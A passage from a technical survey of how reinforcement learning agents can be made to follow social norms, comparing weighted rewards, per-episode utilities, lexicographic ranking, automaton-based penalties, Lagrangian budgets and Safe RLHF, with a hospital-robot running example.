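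|---|---|---|---|
| Original corridor | 10, −2 | 7, 0 | Above 1.5 |
| Same corridor, task reward times ten | 100, −2 | 70, 0 | Above 15 |
| Corridor with a better short cut | 16, −1 | 7, 0 | Above 9 |

If an engineer multiplies the task reward by ten to speed up learning, a robot with a norm weight of 2 will now push through the queue, even though the people in it mind being displaced as much as before. The same weight also fails in the corridor with the better short cut, where breaking the norm scores 14 and keeping it scores 7. A weight prevents every breach only if it exceeds the highest gain per breach the robot will ever encounter, and tests in one corridor do not reveal that maximum.

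If both rewards have known limits, a designer can calculate a weight from those limits. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) does this for search agents, which look up information to answer questions. The answer's score and the agent's progress in finding relevant material both lie between 0 and 1, and progress has a weight of 0.25. A perfect answer therefore always outranks a completely wrong one, but a partly correct answer can still outrank a better one. For example, an answer that scores 0.5 with full progress beats one that scores 0.6 with none. Before training with any of the weights, the researchers applied several to 3,840 saved runs to see how often each would change the ranking.

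Suppose that the hospital robot's task return can't differ by more than 20 points between any two trips, and that every breach lowers its norm return by at least one point. Any weight above 20 then rules out breaches, provided that a trip without a breach is always possible. To rely on this, the designer has to be sure that the difference in task return can't exceed 20 points.

### Compromises that no weight selects

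A weighted sum of task and norm returns can fail to select the only compromise between them, whatever the weights. Suppose a robot can learn three policies, whose task and norm returns are (10, 0), (4.5, 4.5) and (0, 10). The middle policy is Pareto-optimal among the three, but with weights w₁ and w₂ it scores only 4.5(w₁ + w₂). The better of the two extremes scores ten times the larger weight, which is at least 5(w₁ + w₂), so the middle policy is never selected. A designer who tries different weights will see the robot switch from ignoring the norm to ignoring the task, and may wrongly conclude that no compromise exists. If the middle policy earned 5.5 on each objective, equal weights would select it.

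As with the coin toss between routes, a robot that alternates between the extremes does better on average, with (5, 5). A good average is enough when only totals matter, as with a monthly electricity budget. It is not enough when every episode must be acceptable, because the robot earns nothing for the norm in half of its episodes and does none of its job in the other half.

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, express the difference with a utility function u, which turns an episode's list of returns **G** into one number. A designer can apply it to the average of many episodes or to each episode separately:

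$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf G]\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf G)\big]$$

If u is the smaller of an episode's two returns, the episode is only as good as the worse one. Applying u to the average returns gives 5 for the alternating policy and 4.5 for the middle policy. Applying it to each episode and then averaging gives 0 and 4.5. With a weighted sum, the two calculations always agree, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. So no choice of weights can express a preference for behaving acceptably in every episode.

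Singh and colleagues tested how much this matters in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and tries to stay alive. In one test, each harmless animal the agent killed counted as a violation, although the agent could also get food by farming. An agent with no norm reward killed at least one animal in 95% of its episodes. They then compared agents trained on a weighted sum, agents with a limit on their average number of kills, and agents whose game score counted only while they had killed at most one animal in the current episode.

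On a chart of average score against average violations, all the methods fell on the same curve. They differed in how the violations were spread over episodes:

| Trained on | Average game score | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A budget for each episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| A limit on the average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| A weighted sum | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

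This comparison makes the weighted sum look worse than it is, because its norm weight was only 0.1. The weighted-sum agent killed about 75% more often per step than the agent with a budget for each episode, so the low weight partly explains the poor results in its worst episodes. With a higher weight, the average in the worst tenth fell to 1.18, but the score fell to 32.9. The effect is therefore real but fairly small in this test, which covers one game with three training runs per setting. The gap was larger in a second test, where the norm limited how much wood the agent could cut. The agent with a budget for each episode committed more than one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the agent with a limit on its average, but one of the training runs in that test collapsed.

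Training on a utility for each episode requires a change to what the agent observes. Whether another kill is acceptable depends on how many the agent has already made, so Singh and colleagues added running totals to its view of the game. At each step, they rewarded it with the change in utility since the previous step. Without discounting, these changes add up to the utility of the whole episode. Singh and colleagues also gave the running totals to an agent trained on a weighted sum. It behaved like the other weighted-sum agents, so the extra information alone does not explain the result.

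### Calculating a weight that guarantees compliance

If a norm allows no exceptions, the designer can look for a weight high enough to make compliance certain. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, show how to calculate the smallest one. Their norm reward has two parts. The agent loses a point for each norm it violates, and gains up to a point for each praiseworthy act, whether or not a norm requires it. They call a policy ethical if it never violates a norm and collects as much of the praise reward as any policy could. Among the ethical policies, they want the agent to learn the one with the highest task return. The calculation has three steps:

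1. Compute the convex coverage set, the policies that some weight would select.
2. Within this set, find the policy with the highest norm return and the runner-up.
3. Find the weight at which the two policies tie, and choose any weight above it.

If the best policy for the norm has returns (V₀*, Vₙ*) and the runner-up has (V₀′, Vₙ′), the third step solves

$$V_0^{*}+w\,V_n^{*}>V_0'+w\,V_n'$$

and the inequality must hold in every state.

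Their example is a commuter who finds garbage blocking the path. Throwing it aside is quick but may hit somebody, and carrying it to a bin takes longer. The agent earns 20 points at its destination and loses one for every step elsewhere. Three policies make up the convex coverage set:

| Policy | Task return | Norm return | Selected when the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the garbage aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.5 | Below 5.2 |
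| Avoids hitting anyone | 1.43 | 0.12 | Between 5.2 and 7 |
| Carries it to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | Above 7 |

The last two policies tie when 0.59 + 0.24w = 1.43 + 0.12w, which gives w = 7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used a weight of 7.1, and an agent with a standard learning algorithm took fewer than 1,500 episodes to settle on carrying the garbage to the bin.

Skipping the first step and comparing the best policy for the norm with the second-best can set the weight too low. In the hospital corridor, the second-best policy for the norm is squeezing past the tail of the queue, which has returns of 8 and −1.5. Going around beats it once the weight exceeds 0.67, but at a weight of 0.7, pushing through still scores 8.6 and going around only 7. Squeezing past is not in the convex coverage set, so the full method excludes it and compares going around with pushing through, which gives the correct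 threshold of 1.5.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a sufficient weight always exists if the environment has finitely many states and actions and at least one ethical policy is possible. Every unethical policy has a strictly lower norm return than an ethical one, so some finite weight gives it a lower total return. Only finitely many policies need considering, so the highest of these weights is enough for all of them. With infinitely many states or actions, the argument can fail. For example, a robot might be able to lean into a queue by any distance d, gaining d points for the task and losing d² for the norm. The task gain per unit of norm loss is 1/d, which grows without limit as d shrinks, so at any weight a small enough intrusion still raises the total return.

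The guarantee has other conditions. The designer must know how the robot's actions change its surroundings well enough to compute the returns, and must repeat the calculation when a corridor or a task reward changes. The agent must also learn the optimal policy, which a neural network may not do. The definition of ethical behaviour is demanding, since the agent must do as much praiseworthy work as it can before its task counts at all. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues concede that this definition may look too restrictive, but argue that a guarantee requires it.

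Their norm reward is also handwritten. They argue that observation teaches an agent people's habits, which may not be ethical. Another reason not to combine this method with a learned reward is practical. A weight high enough to rule out every real breach can also make the agent act on tiny errors in the reward. Suppose a network trained on the porters' trips gives going around a norm return of 0 and the long way 0.01, a difference that is pure noise. The long way is now the best policy for the norm, so the method will choose a weight that gives it the highest total return. This requires 5 + 0.01w > 7, so the weight must exceed 200, and the robot will take the long way on every trip.

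### Asking people to compare behaviour

Another way to set the weights is to infer them from people's judgements. In MORAL (multi-objective reinforced active learning), a person compares two recorded episodes and picks the better one. Peschl and colleagues designed it for several experts who may follow different norms. MORAL fits the weights after learning the rewards, so the rewards' arbitrary scale matters less. It also avoids having to train a policy for every possible weight first. Peschl argues in his thesis that such training may be infeasible, and is often unnecessary when people already have strong views about what should come first.

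MORAL starts by learning a separate reward for each expert with AIRL, an adversarial method for inferring rewards from demonstrations. Each run of AIRL also produces a policy that imitates the expert. MORAL divides each expert's reward by the absolute value of the imitating policy's average return, so that every imitator has an average return of 1 or −1 on its own reward. Without this step, a reward that happened to have a huge scale could let one answer rule out nearly all the possible weights. The division becomes unstable if the imitator's average return is close to zero, which could happen with a reward that only penalises rare breaches. The designer can then add the task reward to the learned rewards.

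Next comes a model of how people answer. For two episodes τᵢ and τⱼ, let **r**(τ) be the list of total rewards in an episode and **w** the unknown weights. MORAL uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

$$P(\tau_i\succ\tau_j\mid\mathbf w)=\frac{\exp(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf r(\tau_i))}{\exp(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf r(\tau_i))+\exp(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf r(\tau_j))}$$

A person usually prefers the episode with the higher weighted sum but sometimes picks the other, most often when the two are close. At first, the method treats all lists of non-negative weights with a length of at most 1 as equally likely. After n answers q₁ to qₙ, Bayes' rule gives

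$$p(\mathbf w\mid q_1,\dots,q_n)\;\propto\;p(\mathbf w)\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(q_t\mid\mathbf w)$$

As an example of the update, suppose that only two pairs of weights are possible. A nurse watches the robot push through the queue on one trip and go around it on another, and she prefers the second trip.

| Weights (task, norm) | Chance of this answer | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
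| 0.9, 0.3 | 0.11 | 50% | 13% |
| 0.3, 0.9 | 0.71 | 50% | 87% |

The robot trains on the average of the possible weights. Before the answer, this average is 0.6 for each objective, so pushing through scores higher than going around, 4.8 to 4.2. After the answer, the average is about 0.38 for the task and 0.82 for the norm, so going around scores higher, 2.7 to 2.2.

People's time is scarce, so MORAL tries to ask informative questions. It gives each pair of episodes the score

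$$\min\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf w}\big[1-P(\tau_i\succ\tau_j\mid\mathbf w)\big],\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf w}\big[1-P(\tau_j\succ\tau_i\mid\mathbf w)\big]\Big)$$

Roughly, this measures how much of the remaining uncertainty the less informative answer would remove. In the example, the choice between pushing through and going around scores 0.41. The choice between going around and the long way scores only 0.25, because both pairs of weights favour going around. Taken literally, the formula gives two identical episodes 0.5, the highest possible score, although the answer would reveal nothing. Peschl and colleagues' implementation samples the weights with a simpler preference formula, min(1, exp(**w** · Δ)), where Δ is the difference between the two lists of rewards. Using that formula in the score as well gives identical episodes a score of 0.

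Comparing all possible pairs would take too long, so the method samples pairs from the agent's recent episodes and keeps the best one. The whole loop is as follows:

1. Average the weights over their current probabilities.
2. Train the agent for a while on the weighted sum, sampling pairs of its episodes along the way.
3. Show the highest-scoring pair to a person and record the answer.
4. Update the probabilities and return to step 1.

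Peschl and colleagues also extend the earlier result that AIRL penalises departures from the demonstrators' behaviour. With k experts and weights that add up to one, the agent minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\tau)\,\|\,p_i(\tau)\big)$$

where pᵢ is the model of expert i's behaviour. If the designer adds a task reward, the agent maximises it minus a penalty of this form. Each answer thus adjusts how costly it is for the agent to depart from one expert's behaviour compared with another's.

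MORAL has the same limits as other weighted sums. If someone prefers the (4.5, 4.5) policy to both extremes, no weights fit their answers. The best fit is a weight of zero on everything, which is how the model represents a person who answers at random. Comparisons also don't determine which weight to use in a new place. Any weight above 1.5 agrees with the nurse's preference in the first corridor, but in the corridor with the better short cut, the robot needs a weight above 9 to keep it from pushing in. The nurse would give the same answer whether she would trade two people's places in the queue for a large enough gain or thinks that nobody should ever push in.

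### What MORAL achieved in two grid worlds

Peschl and colleagues first tested the method in Emergency, a 6 × 6 grid much like the burning warehouse, with six lost people and 75 steps per episode. The agent earns 0.1 for each step it spends at a fire extinguisher and nothing for saving people. AIRL used 50 demonstrations by another program to learn the norm of saving people. The agent then trained for six million steps, which included 25 questions about which of two episodes was better. The answer was always the episode with more people saved or, in a tie, the one with more time at the extinguisher.

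As a baseline, the researchers used deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, a 2017 method that trains a neural network to predict a reward directly from comparisons.

| Method | Comparisons | People saved, out of 6 | Steps at the extinguisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 25 | 5.76 | 40.08 |
| Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences | 1,000 | 5.62 | 12.32 |

With only 10 questions, MORAL consistently saved everyone, but it spent less time on the fire. MORAL started with the task reward and the demonstrations, while the other method had to learn about both people and fire from comparisons alone. Peschl and colleagues gave the other method more comparisons to make up for this, and explain that a fixed task reward is hard to combine with a learned reward that keeps changing. The result shows that demonstrations and a known task reward can replace many comparisons, but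 not that MORAL makes better use of the same evidence.

The second test, Delivery, contains a conflict between norms. Its 16 × 16 grid has 12 delivery points, 12 people who need help, 12 dirty tiles and 8 vases that break if the agent steps on them. The agent has 50 steps, too few to do everything. One set of demonstrations shows helping, the other shows cleaning, and the demonstrators in both try to avoid the vases. Each run had a target ratio, such as three deliveries to one person helped and one tile cleaned. The answer to each comparison was the episode closer to that ratio, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

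With 25 questions per run, most of the policies matched their targets closely. They covered a wide range of compromises, and few were clearly worse than another. Low divergence from the target would be weak evidence of success by itself, because divergence depends only on proportions. An agent that makes three deliveries, helps one person and cleans one tile has the same divergence as one that does twice as much of each. The agents broke more vases as the weight on deliveries rose, because the delivery reward has no term for vases.

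The rival method, this time with 5,000 comparisons, only roughly matched the targets in the three settings that Peschl and colleagues tried. In two of them it did not learn to avoid vases, perhaps because it seldom produced episodes with few broken vases that the comparisons could favour. But each comparison was decided in favour of the episode closer to MORAL's own average results, so the rival could at best equal MORAL.

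When MORAL selected the questions, asking more of them brought the agent closer to its target ratio, but agents that asked 50 random questions did worse than agents that asked 25. Peschl and colleagues then replaced some of the answers with random ones. Replacing one in ten raised the error sharply, and the further increases from replacing more were smaller. Even with three in ten replaced, MORAL's questions gave slightly better results than random questions with perfect answers.

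In the last test, every answer favoured the episode in which the agent broke more vases, yet the agent broke fewer as training went on. Both experts avoided vases, so both learned rewards penalised breaking them, and because weights cannot be negative, no answer could turn that penalty into a bonus. However, the researchers left the delivery reward out of this test. If they had included it, such answers could have shifted weight towards deliveries, and in the main experiment more weight on deliveries went with more broken vases. Peschl and colleagues state that this protection is guaranteed only if every reward on the list leads to safe behaviour.

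Programs generated all the demonstrations and answers in these experiments, so the results don't show whether people can answer such questions well. The simulated mistakes were also random, while human mistakes can be systematic and so harder to correct. If a nurse always overlooks the people at the back of the queue, asking her more questions does not average out the error.

### Is a single reward enough?

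Setting weights assumes that agents need separate rewards, which is disputed. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, propose that an agent could acquire perception, language, social intelligence and other abilities simply by learning to maximise a reward given as a single number at each step, without a special formulation for each ability. They acknowledge multi-objective methods but regard them as solutions to special cases, because one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives.

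Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, dispute this on several grounds. Their mathematical objection is that a weighted sum cannot select some Pareto-optimal policies, and that a single number cannot represent certain preferences, such as a strict ranking of objectives. They also reverse the claim about special cases, arguing that a single reward is a list with one entry, so methods for lists of rewards cover it too.

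The mathematical objection holds against weighted sums but is weaker against single rewards in general. Singh and colleagues' per-episode agent learns from one number at each step, but that number is a nonlinear function of the running totals, not a weighted sum. With the right utility function, such an agent could select the (4.5, 4.5) policy. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also prove that in a finite environment, one large enough weight produces the same choice as ranking the norm strictly above the task. Single rewards can therefore do more than Vamplew and colleagues allow. In both cases, though, the designers started with separate objectives and decided how they should relate before combining them.

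Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Evolution selects for reproduction alone, but the animals it produces have many drives, including hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. The brain may compare these drives on a common scale, but their weights change with circumstances. Food, for example, matters more to a hungry animal. This doesn't settle the question, because a single reward can also depend on how hungry the agent is. Silver and colleagues could add that an agent with one external reward might develop several internal ones, as animals did. Vamplew and colleagues accept that this is conceivable but think it is more practical to build the objectives in.

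Vamplew and colleagues' practical arguments are stronger. An agent that has learned about each objective separately can change its behaviour almost at once when priorities change, because it has already learned what other weights would require. If a hospital decides that queues matter twice as much as before, a robot trained this way can switch to another policy, while one trained only on the combined reward must learn again. Vamplew and colleagues also want agents to notice unfamiliar trade-offs. If a parrot gets loose in an automated factory, a system that has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production could hand the decision to a person or shut down safely. They also argue, as do Hayes and colleagues, that separate objectives would make mistakes easier to diagnose.

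In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues illustrate how much intelligence a simple reward could produce with an agent that earns one point for each round pebble it collects. The agent might learn to use tools, study the tides, persuade people to help and set up a company. Vamplew and colleagues are also uneasy about this example, which they compare to the thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that consumes every available resource to make paperclips. Adding objectives helps here only if they include what the pebble collector would otherwise destroy, and someone still has to identify those things.

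Much of the disagreement arises because people are asking different questions. Silver and colleagues ask what could produce intelligence, while a hospital has to decide how its robot should treat people in a queue, and it cannot do that well if the trade-off is hidden in a single number. In practice, researchers working on ethical agents have often favoured separate rewards. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, found that many approaches add an ethical reward to the ordinary one. It recommends that researchers treat the usefulness of multi-objective and constrained methods as established and work on how to represent ethics within them.

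## Using priorities, limits and reputation instead of weights

A weight sets how much task reward an agent will give up to follow the norm, and the right weight changes whenever the task reward or the corridor changes. Designers have more stable options, such as ranking the norm above the task, capping the number of breaches, or making the task reward depend on the agent's recent behaviour. They can also keep numerical penalties but base them on the history of an episode and use a search to set their size.

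### Ranking the norm above the task

In a lexicographic ordering, the task counts only between options that tie on the norm. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, present algorithms that learn such policies. One family keeps a separate set of Q-values for each objective. A Q-value estimates the return the agent will get if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. To choose an action, the agent filters its options:

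1. Start with every action available in the current state.
2. Keep the actions whose norm Q-value is the best, or within a tiny tolerance of it.
3. Among these, keep the actions with the best task Q-value, and pick one at random if several remain.

Alcaraz works through the example of an autonomous taxi. A customer is waiting at the roadside in a city with a 50 km/h speed limit. The norms forbid stopping on the road because there is a parking space nearby.

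| Action | Norm Q-value | Task Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | −1 | 100 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | −1 | 80 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 0 | 60 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 0 | 40 |

The taxi discards the first two actions because of the norm and then picks 50 km/h. Multiplying the task rewards by ten would not change this choice. Neufeld (2022) proves in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* that the size of the penalty does not matter either. Doubling the penalty doubles every norm return, so their order stays the same.

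The filter also has to apply during learning. In Skalse and colleagues' version of Q-learning, the agent updates its estimate for objective i by

$$Q_i(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,Q_i(s,a)+\eta\Big(r_i+\gamma\max_{a'\in\Delta_i(s')}Q_i(s',a')\Big)$$

where η is the learning rate and Δᵢ(s′) contains only those actions in the next state that survive the filters of all higher objectives. Without this restriction, the taxi would drive towards the customer expecting 100 points for a stop that the norm will not let it make.

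Skalse and colleagues prove that the method converges to the right policy if there are finitely many states and actions, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the tolerance is smaller than the smallest gap between the true Q-values of any two actions. In general, this gap can't be known in advance.

Training is finite in practice, so agents can still break norms after it. Neufeld trained agents for 9,000 games of a very small Pac-Man, with one ghost in a 5 × 3 maze and a norm against eating it. An ordinary agent ate 0.85 ghosts per game. A ranked agent and a weighted-sum agent learned the same policy, and each ate 0.14. When a separate program also blocked forbidden actions during play, both agents' rates fell to 0.001. Blocking was much less successful on its own. It stopped the ordinary agent from eating ghosts, but the agent's average score dropped from 442 to 25. Neufeld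 compares this to a car that has to turn back because it finds out that a road crosses private land only when it gets there. A car that had learned about the prohibition would have taken another route from the start.

### The car that stays in the garage

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, point out a more basic problem. Suppose a self-driving car's highest-ranked norm is to avoid collisions. Leaving the garage always carries a small risk of collision, while staying there carries none. The two options never tie on this norm, so the car stays parked, whatever its passenger wants.

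The hospital robot would do the same. If going around the queue has a 1 in 10,000 chance of displacing one person, its expected norm return is −0.0001. Staying in the pharmacy has norm and task returns of 0. A strict ranking keeps the robot in the pharmacy, while a weighted sum would send it out at any norm weight below 70,000. Tiny errors in a learned norm reward can also keep it there, under either a strict ranking or a very high weight.

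One of Skalse and colleagues' tests fits this pattern. Agents had to cross a large grid with unsafe squares, with a 10% chance of moving in a random direction at each step. Their Q-value agent, which used a neural network instead of a table, was the safest of all the agents but earned no reward. They don't explain why. Their other lexicographic agents, which adjust the policy directly, earned the most reward of any method and were about as safe as most of the competing methods.

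The opposite can happen when the norm is too hard to learn. In a simulated road junction with dense traffic, every agent collided about as often as one that acted at random, yet the lexicographic agents still got better at reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues consider this a graceful way to fail, but it is a poor one for a norm, because a car that cannot learn to avoid collisions should not be getting better at completing its trips.

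### Allowing some tolerance

Alcaraz relaxes the ranking with a margin δ, which the designer chooses. The agent keeps every action whose norm Q-value is within δ of the best, and only then compares task Q-values. The thesis gives this example:

| Action | Norm Q-value | Task Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | −1 | 20 |
| c | −0.2 | 15 |

A strict ranking selects action a. With a margin of δ = 0.3, actions a and c both pass the norm filter, and the agent chooses c. In the hospital, a margin of 0.001 would be enough to get the robot out of the pharmacy. The margin also protects against errors from unfinished learning, when two equally good actions might have estimates of 0.999 and 0.998.

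Within the margin, however, the agent ignores the norm entirely. It would choose c even if c earned only 10.01. When Alcaraz tested a simulated taxi with a margin of 1, the agent took a short cut over the pavement, which earned more but violated the norm once. The strict agent did not take the short cut.

Alcaraz also suggests setting the margin as a percentage of the gap between the norm Q-values of the best and worst available actions. With 10%, the cut-off in the example is −0.1, so the agent chooses a. But if a fourth action with a norm Q-value of −10 became available, the cut-off would drop to −1, and the agent would choose b. Adding a very bad action would therefore make the agent less strict about the others, even though it never takes the bad one.

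Small margins can also add up, because the agent may use the full margin at every step. Skalse and colleagues use a tolerance that works in the same way, and prove that the norm return eventually falls short of the best possible by at most δ/(1 − γ). With a margin δ of 0.3 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, that bound is 30. This is a worst case, but a designer still cannot treat a margin of 0.3 as a limit of 0.3 breaches per trip.

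A fixed threshold looks like a better way to set such a limit than a margin. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) illustrates the difference with travel times. A margin might allow a trip to take up to 20% longer than the fastest possible one, while a threshold might allow up to 30 minutes. An agent with a threshold treats all options that meet it as equally good at following the norm.

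Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, the usual learning algorithm for thresholds, considers only future returns and ignores what has already happened. For example, if a robot is allowed to displace at most one person per trip, it may displace a second person because doing so still meets the threshold when counting starts after the first. Tercan and Prabhu also found that the algorithm performs poorly on a common type of problem, in which the main objective is to reach a goal and the others measure the quality of the route. Agents may then fail to reach the goal. Tercan and Prabhu instead adjust the policy directly, in directions that improve one objective while preserving the more important ones.

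### Penalties that depend on history

Many norms depend on what happened earlier, such as who joined a queue first. Normative restraining bolts handle them by giving the agent a small memory for each norm. The memory is a finite automaton, a machine that switches between a few states as it reads facts about the world.

For the queue, three states are enough. The automaton begins in "outside" and moves to "waiting" when the robot joins at the back. If the robot moves to the front while the automaton is still in "outside", the automaton enters "violation". Whenever any automaton reaches its violation state, the agent loses the penalty for that norm:

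$$R'=R-\sum_{i\in V}r_i$$

Here R is the task reward, V is the set of norms just violated, and rᵢ is the penalty for norm i. The automaton then resets so that it can detect the next violation. For a norm with a deadline, it returns to its first state. For a norm that must hold continuously, it returns to its previous state, so the agent receives the penalty again for every further step that violates the norm.

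The agent sees its surroundings and the state of each automaton, so it can learn that moving to the front is fine after waiting. But ten automata with three states each multiply the number of situations by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler therefore replace tables with neural networks, which need only 30 extra inputs in this example.

Restraining bolts punish violations instead of rewarding compliance because an agent also counts as complying with a norm when the norm doesn't apply. If compliance earned points, the agent could collect more of them by prolonging the episode.

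Neufeld and colleagues tested the method on Pac-Man, in a 5 × 18 maze with 55 food pellets and two ghosts. Winning earns 500 points. The "vegan" norm forbids eating any ghost. The "vegetarian" version permits eating the blue ghost but not the orange one. These are the results for deep Q-networks (DQN), which estimate Q-values with a neural network:

| Norm | Violations per game | Games won | Average score |
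|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.71 (ghosts eaten) | 84% | 1,490 |
| Vegan | 0.0089 | 93% | 869 |
| Vegetarian | 0.053 | 90% | 1,214 |

The vegan agent's lower score does not mean that it played worse. Its score fell by 621 points, less than the 742 points that 3.71 ghosts are worth at 200 points each. The highest possible score was 1,795, including 800 points for four ghosts, so an agent that eats none can score at most 995. The vegan agent got 87% of that, and the agent without norms got 83% of the full 1,795.

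The method can also handle norms that conflict. A "hungry" norm requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100, which contradicts the vegan norm. With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly in small steps, the agent broke the hungry norm in 4% of games and ate about one ghost per game, the minimum the hungry norm requires. DQN did badly on the same two norms, breaking the hungry norm in 41% of games, winning only 18% and scoring 44 on average. Since it ate only 0.09 ghosts per game, it must have ended about half its games without eating a ghost or reaching 100 points, which violates neither norm.

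Neufeld and colleagues also added a norm that applies only after a violation. If Pac-Man eats a ghost, he must stop for one turn. Both kinds of agent almost always obeyed this norm. When agents learned from screen images instead of prepared features, they could follow the vegan, vegetarian and hungry norms separately, but training failed on conflicting norms. The researchers attribute the failure to the delay between not eating a ghost and being penalised for it.

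People wrote all these norms by hand, and the automata received a signal from the game when a ghost had been eaten. A hospital robot would need to recognise a queue and its front and back, and any mistake would lead to undeserved or missing penalties. The experiment therefore shows how to enforce a known norm, but not how to find an unwritten one.

Penalties are much less effective when the agent cannot tell what the norm is. *NormGym* (2026), a test of whether agents can learn norms through social interaction, trained DQN agents with and without penalties of 20 per norm violation and 5 per collision. With one network design, the penalties cut task success from 100% to 10.7% in familiar layouts. The share of episodes in which the agent both completed the task and followed the norm rose only from 6.7% to 8.0%. A possible explanation is that the agents with penalties often just waited, which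 is an easy way to avoid punishment without understanding the norm. The test added or removed both penalties together, so it does not separate their effects.

### Searching for the penalties

The penalties in a restraining bolt are weights, and somebody has to set them. For small environments, a designer can calculate them from the convex coverage set, but this took up to 256 GB of memory for only two norms in an earlier test. Neufeld and colleagues instead search by trial. For each set of norms, a program tries 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000 and uses the results so far to decide what to try next. For each combination, it trains five agents and plays 1,000 games with each. It then gives the combination the score

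$$\zeta=\frac{\text{average return}}{\text{maximum return}}+\sum_i b^{\,w(i)}\left(1-\frac{\text{average violations of norm }i}{\text{maximum violations}}\right)$$

Each norm i has a whole-number rank w(i). More important norms have higher ranks, and two norms can share a rank. The parameter b, which is at least 1, determines how strict the ranking is.

If two norms have ranks 1 and 2 and b = 10, their terms count 10 and 100 times as much as the task term. Suppose agent B violates the more important, rank-2 norm more often than agent A, by 1% of the maximum, but violates the rank-1 norm less often, by 20% of the maximum. B loses 100 × 0.01 = 1 and gains 10 × 0.2 = 2, so it scores higher. With b = 100, B would lose 100 and gain only 20. The search switches from B to A at b = 20. As b grows, the search approaches a strict ranking, which leads to the parked car.

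Neufeld and colleagues used b = 10. They also calculated which penalties the search would have picked with other values of b, for an agent with the hungry norm ranked above the vegetarian one. Larger values slightly improved compliance with the hungry norm but led to many more violations of the vegetarian norm.

So the designer still sets an exchange rate, but between the scores and violation counts of trained agents, which are easier to judge than the penalty of 1,637 that the search found for the vegan norm. As with weighted sums, penalties can only select policies in the convex coverage set. The search is also slow. Training one agent for 20 million steps takes around five hours on a single processor core, so 100 trials with five such agents each would take about 2,500 core-hours.

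### Limits that adjust their own penalty

A designer may find it easier to say how many breaches are acceptable than how bad each one is. A constrained problem takes such a limit as its starting point, whether people wrote it down or an algorithm inferred it from demonstrations. The Lagrangian method solves the problem by turning the limit into a penalty and adjusting that penalty during training:

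$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\max_\pi\; J(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_c(\pi)-\alpha\big),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_c(\pi)-\alpha)\big)$$

J is the expected task return, J_c the expected cost and α the budget. The multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of cost, and η sets how fast λ changes. λ rises when the agent exceeds its budget and falls when the agent stays below it.

The hospital robot usually has to choose between pushing through the queue (10 points, two people displaced) and going around (7 points, nobody displaced). The budget is 0.1 people per trip, and η is 0.5. With λ = 0, the robot pushes through and exceeds its budget by 1.9, so λ rises to 0.95. Pushing through still scores higher, 8.1 to 7, so the robot does it again and λ rises to 1.9. Now pushing through scores only 6.2, and the robot goes around. It is then 0.1 under budget on every trip, so λ falls by 0.05 each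 time. When λ drops below 1.5, the robot pushes through once more, and λ jumps back up. The cycle settles at one push in 20 trips, which displaces an average of 0.1 people per trip and so meets the budget exactly.

The multiplier has thus reached the weight of 1.5 automatically. If an engineer multiplies the task reward by ten, λ will rise until it fluctuates around 15. The designer doesn't have to change anything, because the budget is measured in displaced people, which doesn't depend on the scale of the reward.

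However, the agent has to break the norm to find the right penalty, so this kind of training should be done in a simulator. Training may also stop at any point in the cycle, so the finished robot may always push through or never do so. The budget limits only the average, with the effects on single episodes that Singh and colleagues measured. The designer also needs to know which budgets are achievable. If every route carries some risk and the budget is zero, λ will keep rising until the robot stays in the pharmacy, and will rise forever if the robot cannot stay there.

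Skalse and colleagues' other family of algorithms deals with this last problem by combining a ranking with a limit. The agent first learns how well it can do on the norm, then improves on the task without letting its norm score fall more than a small tolerance below that level. The designer doesn't have to guess an achievable budget, but the car can end up parked again if the tolerance is too small.

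### Safe RLHF and its successors

The best-known use of this method for language models is Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on a reward learned from people's comparisons of its answers. Safe RLHF collects two kinds of comparison, one about which answer is more helpful and one about which is more harmful. It trains a reward model r on the first and a cost model c on the second. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes it, the language model then maximises

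$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-\lambda\,(c(x,y)-d)\big]$$

where x is the user's request, y the answer and d the limit on expected cost. Training adjusts λ as it goes, and a further penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. This combines a norm learned from people's judgements with a limit on how far the model may violate it.

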